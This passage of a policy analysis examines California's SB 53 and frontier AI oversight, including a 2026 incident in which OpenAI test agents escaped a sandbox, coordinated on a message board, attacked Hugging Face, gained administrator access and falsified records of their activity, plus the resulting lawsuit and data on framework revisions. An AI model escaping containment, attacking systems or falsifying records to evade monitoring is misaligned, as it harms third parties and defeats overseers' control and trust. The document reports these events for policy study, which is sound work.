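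The good-faith exception covers only statements. A developer that honestly misreads its own framework and leaves out a promised safeguard has still departed from the framework, though a court would presumably treat the mistake as less serious.

### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of this kind of departure when the law was about five weeks old. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to classify its models' risks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the framework calls for special safeguards against a high-risk model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.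 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the framework requires these safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model.

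The two interpretations differ only for a model with high cyber risk and no long-range autonomy, which is how OpenAI describes GPT-5.3-Codex. The state could therefore win either by persuading a court that the safeguards applied to every high-risk model or by proving that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

The second would be difficult. OpenAI said the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed, but it has also said it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the new model as suited to "long-running tasks", which sounds like autonomy, but it also describes users steering the model while it works.

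Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said that the wording of the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or updated it before the release. A short amendment would have been easy and could probably have prevented the dispute, but it wouldn't have made the model any safer. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires a company only to follow a plan it chose itself and be honest about it.

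The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The episode does show that publication helps with detection, since outsiders noticed the apparent gap within days by comparing two public documents. But a prosecutor would then have had to argue over what OpenAI's own phrase meant, for a penalty the company could easily afford.

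### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. Its researchers switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity and put AI agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released.

Agents escaped from the sandbox and, in July, attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. No human had told them to. They were apparently looking for information to help them do well on the test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them were using to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

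Hugging Face detected the breach days after it happened and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's own monitoring had therefore failed to detect the breach. Meta, like Anthropic, soon disclosed that its systems had also gained access to places they shouldn't have.

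OpenAI later let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The two groups also agreed not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded. They could therefore explain what the agents did, but they could not determine whether OpenAI had ignored warnings, which is much of what the state now alleges.

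### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require actual harm. Nobody died or suffered a reported injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves the clause about deception. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tests this clause against the facts known in July. A developer must report under it only if every part applies.

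| What the clause requires | Evidence that it applied | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents got around restrictions and, according to METR's later report, falsified some records of their own activity | In July, the agents might just have been using every available means to finish the task |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception | OpenAI was testing hacking ability inside a sandbox, not deception or attacks on real companies | The incident did begin in an evaluation |
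| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Models carried out a real cyberattack without human direction and evaded control | Financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt |

Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They noted that public accounts didn't yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's finding about the falsified records, published in late August, makes deception much easier to argue. The catastrophic risk requirement remains the main obstacle. The statute lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, so a court could decide that the incident demonstrated that risk. It could equally decide that breaking into one company falls too far short of killing 50 people to do so.

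The state had already taken a position on August 10, when Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He said this before METR published its findings, and his view doesn't bind a court. But it would be awkward for the Attorney General to seek a penalty for a missing report after the office that receives the reports said none was due.

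At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. A spokesperson for the emergency office later said the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Developers regularly file summaries of risk from internal use through a confidential channel, which Cal OES describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These summaries might have given the state some warning, but a developer that hasn't assessed the risk has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty tied to assessments gives a company a reason to skip them or do them badly, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for them.

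### What the state alleges

Bonta announced an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) dates a subpoena to October, and the complaint mentions more than one. Bonta filed the lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI Group PBC (the company) and the OpenAI Foundation. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

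The state mainly alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without enough protection. It claims that the company deliberately left safeguards out of its experimental models, used a flawed test environment, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. It also claims that OpenAI had told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies.

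The complaint also alleges that agents attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and that they obtained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). This is the company's own count of losses of control, which were not necessarily all cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without details.

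OpenAI has allegedly refused to provide those details. In an NPR report, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) writes that the state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If the allegation about the subpoenas is true, the state can't easily tell what is missing from the replies.

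In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also said that OpenAI had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. His statement addresses the claim of obstruction only in general terms and does not establish what OpenAI told the public before the attack.

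### The two legal claims

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove a practice fraudulent, the state must show that it was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company intended to deceive. SB 53 also bans misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk or a developer's compliance with its framework, a limit the Unfair Competition Law doesn't have. A false assurance that engineers constantly watch a sandbox might therefore fall outside SB 53 if the risk it concealed was a breach at another company rather than a catastrophe.

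The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers a whole community. The state argues that any internet-connected computer could be at risk, and that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could reply that the attack hurt one company and a few other organisations rather than the public, and that testing a model for hacking ability is itself a safety measure.

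California courts have ruled both for and against ambitious nuisance claims. Cities and counties won a claim against three lead paint manufacturers and settled for $305 million in 2019, after 19 years of litigation. In 2021, a judge rejected a similar claim against opioid manufacturers.

The front page of the complaint cites only section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which defines unfair competition, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public bodies act against a nuisance. SB 53 is not the stated basis of either claim and does not appear in the opening paragraphs, which set out the state's main accusations. It could still matter indirectly, because Californian courts let the state treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. If the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke include promises in its published framework, the same evidence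 could also support a claim for SB 53's own penalty.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the conduct, return any money it gained through unfair competition and give up the resulting profits. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for one violation.

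The total could be far larger if the court counted violations by how many people the misleading statements reached. With 100,000 violations by each defendant, the maximum would be $500 million. California has won penalties on this scale before. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A developer therefore can't be sure in advance of even the order of magnitude of its expected penalty.

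The orders may matter more than the money. A judge could require better monitoring or stronger containment, which SB 53 requires only of developers that have promised them. But the judge would have to describe these precautions precisely enough for someone to check compliance. If the order only said to test models "safely", the parties would still have to argue in court about what counts as safe, as legislators already have.

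### Whether the safety law was too narrow

One argument that SB 53 was too narrow is that it didn't cover a kind of event that worried lawmakers. The legislature's findings name loss of control as a possible source of catastrophe, yet state officials concluded that the law didn't require a report when hundreds of agents escaped and attacked another company. OpenAI now seems to agree that the law needs work. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

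Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has an interest in being right about his own bill. The bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models wouldn't have stopped an attack that happened before release. Its annual audits support his claim better, because an auditor might have asked about the irregular activity that OpenAI noticed in May. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they didn't regret opposing it, and Khanna prefers federal regulation.

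Another view is that the lawsuit shows the legal system working as the legislature intended. SB 53 expressly adds to a developer's duties under other laws and leaves existing remedies in place, so complying with it does not excuse a developer from those laws. General laws can also reach conduct that the legislature did not foresee when it drafted SB 53, and they are less exposed to federal attempts to override state AI laws.

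General law seems to be a useful supplement for punishing misleading statements and ordering changes, but it is a poor substitute for early reporting. The Attorney General sued four months after the attack and still complained that he didn't know the full extent of the incidents. A reporting law is meant to provide that information, ideally before anyone has to subpoena it.

The lawsuit could discourage voluntary disclosure. The complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own reports, and Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Competitors' lawyers may now advise publishing less. A mandatory rule would reduce the advantage of staying silent, because every developer would have to report the same events.

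Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. To limit the burden, a company dealing with an emergency could send a short notice first and the details later. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate and to update the list of reportable events. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the escape whether or not anyone could prove that the agents meant to deceive the company.

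A wider reporting rule would still have missed some incidents, since OpenAI learned of the attack only from the victim. The reporting duty therefore also needs a minimum standard of monitoring, but SB 53 leaves that standard to the developer's framework.

### New York's proposed tightening

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as SB 53, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not be reportable there in 2027 either. A proposed successor, the RAISE Act 2.0, would strengthen enforcement with daily fines, outside audits and certification by a senior officer.

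The daily fines are the largest change. PYMNTS's figure of $90 million for a repeat violation lasting 30 days works out to $3 million a day, which is the most the current act allows for an entire repeat violation. Daily fines would matter most for a continuing breach, such as selling a model without a safeguard that the developer promised in its framework. Each day the developer spent arguing about the wording would increase the fine. A company in OpenAI's position over GPT-5.3-Codex would then have a strong reason to clarify its framework before release, though it could do so by narrowing the promise.

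An outside auditor could look for breaches that never appear in public documents, such as unread alerts during an internal test. Certification would make it harder for senior managers to claim they didn't know what their company had filed. But heavier fines don't help with conduct that the law doesn't cover, so none of these three changes would by itself make an escape like OpenAI's reportable.

The RAISE Act 2.0 is still a proposal. New York's legislature begins a new two-year session in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

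## Whether binding requirements have changed developers' behaviour

A law changes a developer's behaviour only if the developer would have acted differently without it. For example, if a company's framework promises to test its models for bioweapons risks, SB 53 obliges the company to run that test. If the company would have run it anyway, then even full compliance doesn't mean the law had any effect on testing.

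Researchers can't observe how a company would have behaved without the law, so they usually compare it with similar companies that the law doesn't bind. If safety scores rose from 40 to 60 at companies bound by the law and from 40 to 55 at the others, the law probably caused about 5 points of the 20-point rise. Hardly any such comparisons are possible for frontier AI, because European and Californian law together bind nearly all the leading Western developers, and the Chinese ones have different customers and regulators.

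Comparing the same companies before and after a law took effect also gives only weak evidence of what the law did, because too much else changed in 2026. Models became far better at hacking, agents escaped from test environments, and families sued over deaths that they blamed on chatbots. These events may have led investors and business customers to demand more caution regardless of the law. Companies also prepare for laws in advance, so some of a law's effect comes before it is in force.

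### What developers did voluntarily

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored each company and agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

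The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Anthropic second with 80%, while Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights. (The paper gives the average for weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, since eleven zeros and a top score of 67% can't average more than about 21%.)

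A score of zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did, and some secrecy about security is sensible. High scores are just as hard to interpret. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of the commitments' apparent effect is due to more careful companies signing first.

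The safety frameworks that SB 53 later made enforceable were also voluntary at first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Frameworks scored from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "may consider".

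The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic's scored 34%, OpenAI's 33% and Cohere's, the lowest, 8%. A framework that copied the best available practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have improved a lot by adopting each other's practices. Six other companies, including Mistral, had promised a framework at the Seoul summit but had not published one.

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are consistent because the first measures whether the company could point to public evidence of having done something, and the second measures how its written policy compares with those of industries that have had decades to develop theirs. Stelling and colleagues, who gave the 33%, graded only whether a commitment was present, so a company could earn points for a danger threshold that was far too high. Their employer, SaferAI, had helped one of the companies, G42, write the framework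 that came third.

### Assessments since SB 53 took effect

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison over time, because 35 of its 37 indicators also appeared in the previous edition, from winter 2025. Seven outside experts grade the companies on evidence the institute collects. The evidence for the summer 2026 edition ends on June 3, five months after SB 53 took effect and two months before the European Commission could impose fines.

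| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F |

One of the five American companies improved and two got worse, while none of the three Chinese companies improved and two got worse. The two groups hardly differ, but if SB 53 had quickly made developers much safer, the American companies should have improved clearly relative to the Chinese ones.

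Binding requirements could still have had a modest effect that the grades don't show. The two new indicators cover safety incidents and military use, which gave the experts more reasons to mark companies down. The experts also choose their own weights within each subject, and they mostly see what companies publish. Mistral, which is bound by EU law, came last the first time it was graded, but it didn't answer the institute's survey and may have given the AI Office information that isn't public.

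*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared 12 revisions of seven companies' frameworks with the versions they replaced, commitment by commitment. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share was 78% for revisions before January 1, 2026 and 72% for later ones.

That small fall is weak evidence of changed behaviour, because different companies revised their frameworks in the two periods. The study includes revisions from both periods for only three companies, and the table uses Zhu's counts to compare each company's revisions across the periods. A change to a commitment counts as unannounced if the company's own account of the revision does not show both that the commitment changed and in which direction.

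| Company | Changes that weakened a commitment, before 2026 | Same, 2026 | Unannounced changes, before 2026 | Same, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 93% | 56% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 71% | 38% | 75% | 48% |
| xAI | 59% | 71% | No account published | No account published |

Google DeepMind did better on both measures after SB 53 took effect and Anthropic did worse on both, so the law doesn't seem to have had a uniform effect on revisions. Three companies are too few to support a stronger conclusion, and Zhu makes no causal claim. The coding is also a weakness, since language models did much of it and only Zhu checked it by hand.

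xAI may have failed to meet even California's paperwork requirement. It had 30 days to publish its reasons for its June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes, but Zhu found no explanation. The search may have missed one.

Companies that do explain their revisions can satisfy SB 53 without listing what they changed. Google DeepMind once removed the words "e.g. 2x" from a threshold for how much a model speeds up AI research, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Readers couldn't tell from the announcement that a number had been removed. Zhu therefore proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

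### Documents written because of the law

The clearest effect of SB 53 is a compliance framework that Anthropic published on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. The company presented it in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), and the title strongly suggests that Anthropic produced the framework because of the law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish such a plan.

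Anthropic has published a voluntary safety policy since 2023. In February 2026, it removed radiological and nuclear risks from that policy, along with references to cyber operations. The compliance framework that SB 53 requires covers nuclear risks and cyberattacks, and Anthropic cannot drop them because both fall within the law's definition of catastrophic risk. This effect is small, and listing a risk doesn't ensure that a developer tests for it well, but the difference between the two documents is hard to explain without the law.

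The evidence for the other companies is weaker. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, like Anthropic, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments, by far the most of any revision Zhu traced. But all five companies already had frameworks and would probably have updated them at some point. The experts found that the new versions sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

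Changes to some of these documents are difficult to check. Anthropic's compliance framework had gone through four versions by July 2026, and the company withdrew the first three from its website. Outsiders can read Anthropic's list of changes but can't compare it with the old texts.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Disclosure rules like those in SB 53 don't necessarily stop companies from weakening their standards, even though companies may be reluctant to announce such a change. From September 2023, Anthropic's voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, tied each level of dangerous capability to protections that the company had to have ready first. If Anthropic couldn't prepare them in time, it would pause development and deployment. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

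Williams and Freund describe the other changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic had committed to security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights of more capable models, but it changed this commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry. It also abolished a threshold for models that could do the work of its entry-level researchers. The remaining threshold applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

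Anthropic didn't remove any existing protections. It also promised to report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some used only internally. It promised a public list of safety goals too, but doesn't treat them as firm commitments. Williams and Freund note that the reports cover much the same ground as the risk summaries that SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice already require. The law may therefore have reduced the extra work needed to produce these reports.

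Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if it stopped to build protections and its rivals didn't, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. Neither reason concerns legal liability.

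Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they thought it was better for the company to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honour. They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks.

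SB 53 didn't prevent any of this, and wasn't designed to. Zhu found 86 material changes in this revision. Anthropic published a long explanation, but 58 of the changes were unannounced by the standard in the table, and for 27 of those the explanation didn't even mention the type of commitment involved. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

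It is also unclear whether California could ever have enforced the promise. If only the compliance framework counts as Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the state could penalise the company for departing from that document, but not directly for breaking a promise in its voluntary policy. A company could then avoid direct penalties for breaking its more ambitious promises by making them only in a voluntary policy.

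OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI last revised its framework before SB 53 took effect, so fear of penalties under that law can't be the whole explanation. Competition is a better one. A law that required the same protections from every developer would address Anthropic's main objection, because no rival could gain by skipping them. SB 53 doesn't solve this problem because it lets each company set its own standard.

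### Withheld models, pauses and monitoring

Changes in what a company trains and releases matter more than changes in its documents. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers and could write working attacks for them. The Future of Life Institute attributes such restrictions to the companies' own judgement about what was too dangerous to release freely.

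In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a government changing what a frontier developer offered. But the department used export controls, which are much older than any frontier AI law and let officials act without first proving that a company broke a promise.

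OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training after that summer's escapes. None of the frontier laws required a pause, and Anthropic had already withdrawn its own promise to pause. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, and California's subpoena came later. Anything the companies did before late August can't have been a response to those demands, although they may have acted in anticipation of them.

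The evidence on monitoring is mixed. OpenAI cited its stronger safeguards when it responded to California's lawsuit, but by then it was under pressure from both an embarrassing incident and the lawsuit itself. Anthropic was already monitoring its internal agents when METR tested the system in March, so the summer's incidents can't explain why Anthropic had it. SB 53 might, since it requires large developers to address the risks of internal use, but a company with hundreds of agents working on its own code has good reasons to monitor them anyway.

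Other practices had changed little by June. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its models only after a period of broad internal use. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help a person cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. The EU's Code already called for outside evaluators, but the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone.

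The companies also began to speak more favourably about slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause within days of each other, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support one. All three made a pause conditional on rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify, and none offered to stop first.

### The White House Accord

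If companies accept demanding rules voluntarily, the law may explain less of their behaviour. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to set up controls to detect dangerous capabilities and stop its models from hacking, and an internal team to check that the controls work. Each also agreed to use an independent outside auditor and have a committee of independent board members oversee the whole system.

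On paper, this goes further than California's SB 53, which doesn't require an audit. It would also take effect sooner than the Illinois audits, which don't start until 2028. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said after a December 3 meeting that the companies had agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by that date to review compliance.

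Nobody can fine a company that misses these dates. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor it likes and agree on easy tests, as the factories in Gujarat could before the experiment there. A company that falsely claimed to follow the Accord might still be sued, because California's ban on deceptive business practices also covers statements about voluntary promises.

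Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Even if the six signatories have auditors in January and Microsoft and Amazon don't, the Accord may not be the reason. Companies already planning to hire an auditor would have been the most willing to sign, and any large developer that hires one now may simply be preparing for Illinois's requirements.

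The Accord also has some connection to the threat of law. Its text allows for governments to make the measures law later, though Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories committed to them whether or not that happens. Companies often accept voluntary rules in the hope of avoiding stricter ones. But the Accord came two months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the escapes, so those incidents alone could explain it.

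### Whether the law or the incidents did more

The evidence that the law changed companies' behaviour is strongest where nothing else explains what they did. The compliance framework is one example, and the reports to the European Commission are another. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their escaped agents before the public knew, and they would have had little reason to do so if the Act and its Code hadn't created a duty to report. The reports were incomplete, but they allowed the Commission to ask about the incidents.

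Much of a law's effect may also occur inside companies, where outsiders can't see it. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, tells developers to set up a working group of lawyers, researchers and security staff and compare how they build models with what the statute requires. ZwillGen, a law firm, warns that companies may have to rewrite existing safety documents because misleading statements can now lead to civil liability.

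Suppose a company's lawyer asks for proof of the sentence "we test every model with its tools switched on", and an engineer admits that the team didn't do this for the last two models. The company can run the missing tests or delete the sentence. The law would have caused either change, but only running the tests improves safety. The document ends up accurate either way, so outsiders can't tell from it how often legal review has made models safer rather than just weakened commitments. Most traced changes to frameworks weaken them, which is a reason to suspect that deletion is common, though weakening was just as common before SB 53.

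The argument that the incidents, rather than the laws, changed developers' behaviour rests mainly on timing. The EU's duties had applied for almost a year, and SB 53 for six months, when OpenAI tested hacking agents in a sandbox that didn't hold them, and neither law had prompted it to build a better sandbox. The training pauses, the stronger safeguards and the Accord all came after the escapes. A break-in at another company also puts a developer at immediate risk of losing customers and worrying investors, whereas a fine under SB 53 would be small and slow to arrive.

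The incidents can't explain what companies did before July, such as writing compliance documents and adding commitments to their frameworks. The incidents also raised the chance of punishment under the laws, which is *q* in the earlier model. The Commission's questions were general in August, but by November they concerned specific failures at two companies. Part of what looks like a reaction to the incidents may therefore be a reaction to regulators who now had something to investigate.

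The incidents still look like a more important cause of operational changes than the binding requirements. Companies had left duties unmet when no penalty was near. The large developers did so with their training data summaries, and most of the employers that researchers checked under New York City's Local Law 144 published no audit. The escapes, by contrast, produced visible changes within weeks. Those changes may not last, because fear of a repeat will probably fade if 2027 passes without another serious incident. Developers could then relax any control that no law or contract requires, and auditors in Illinois could start to see in 2028 which controls developers have kept.
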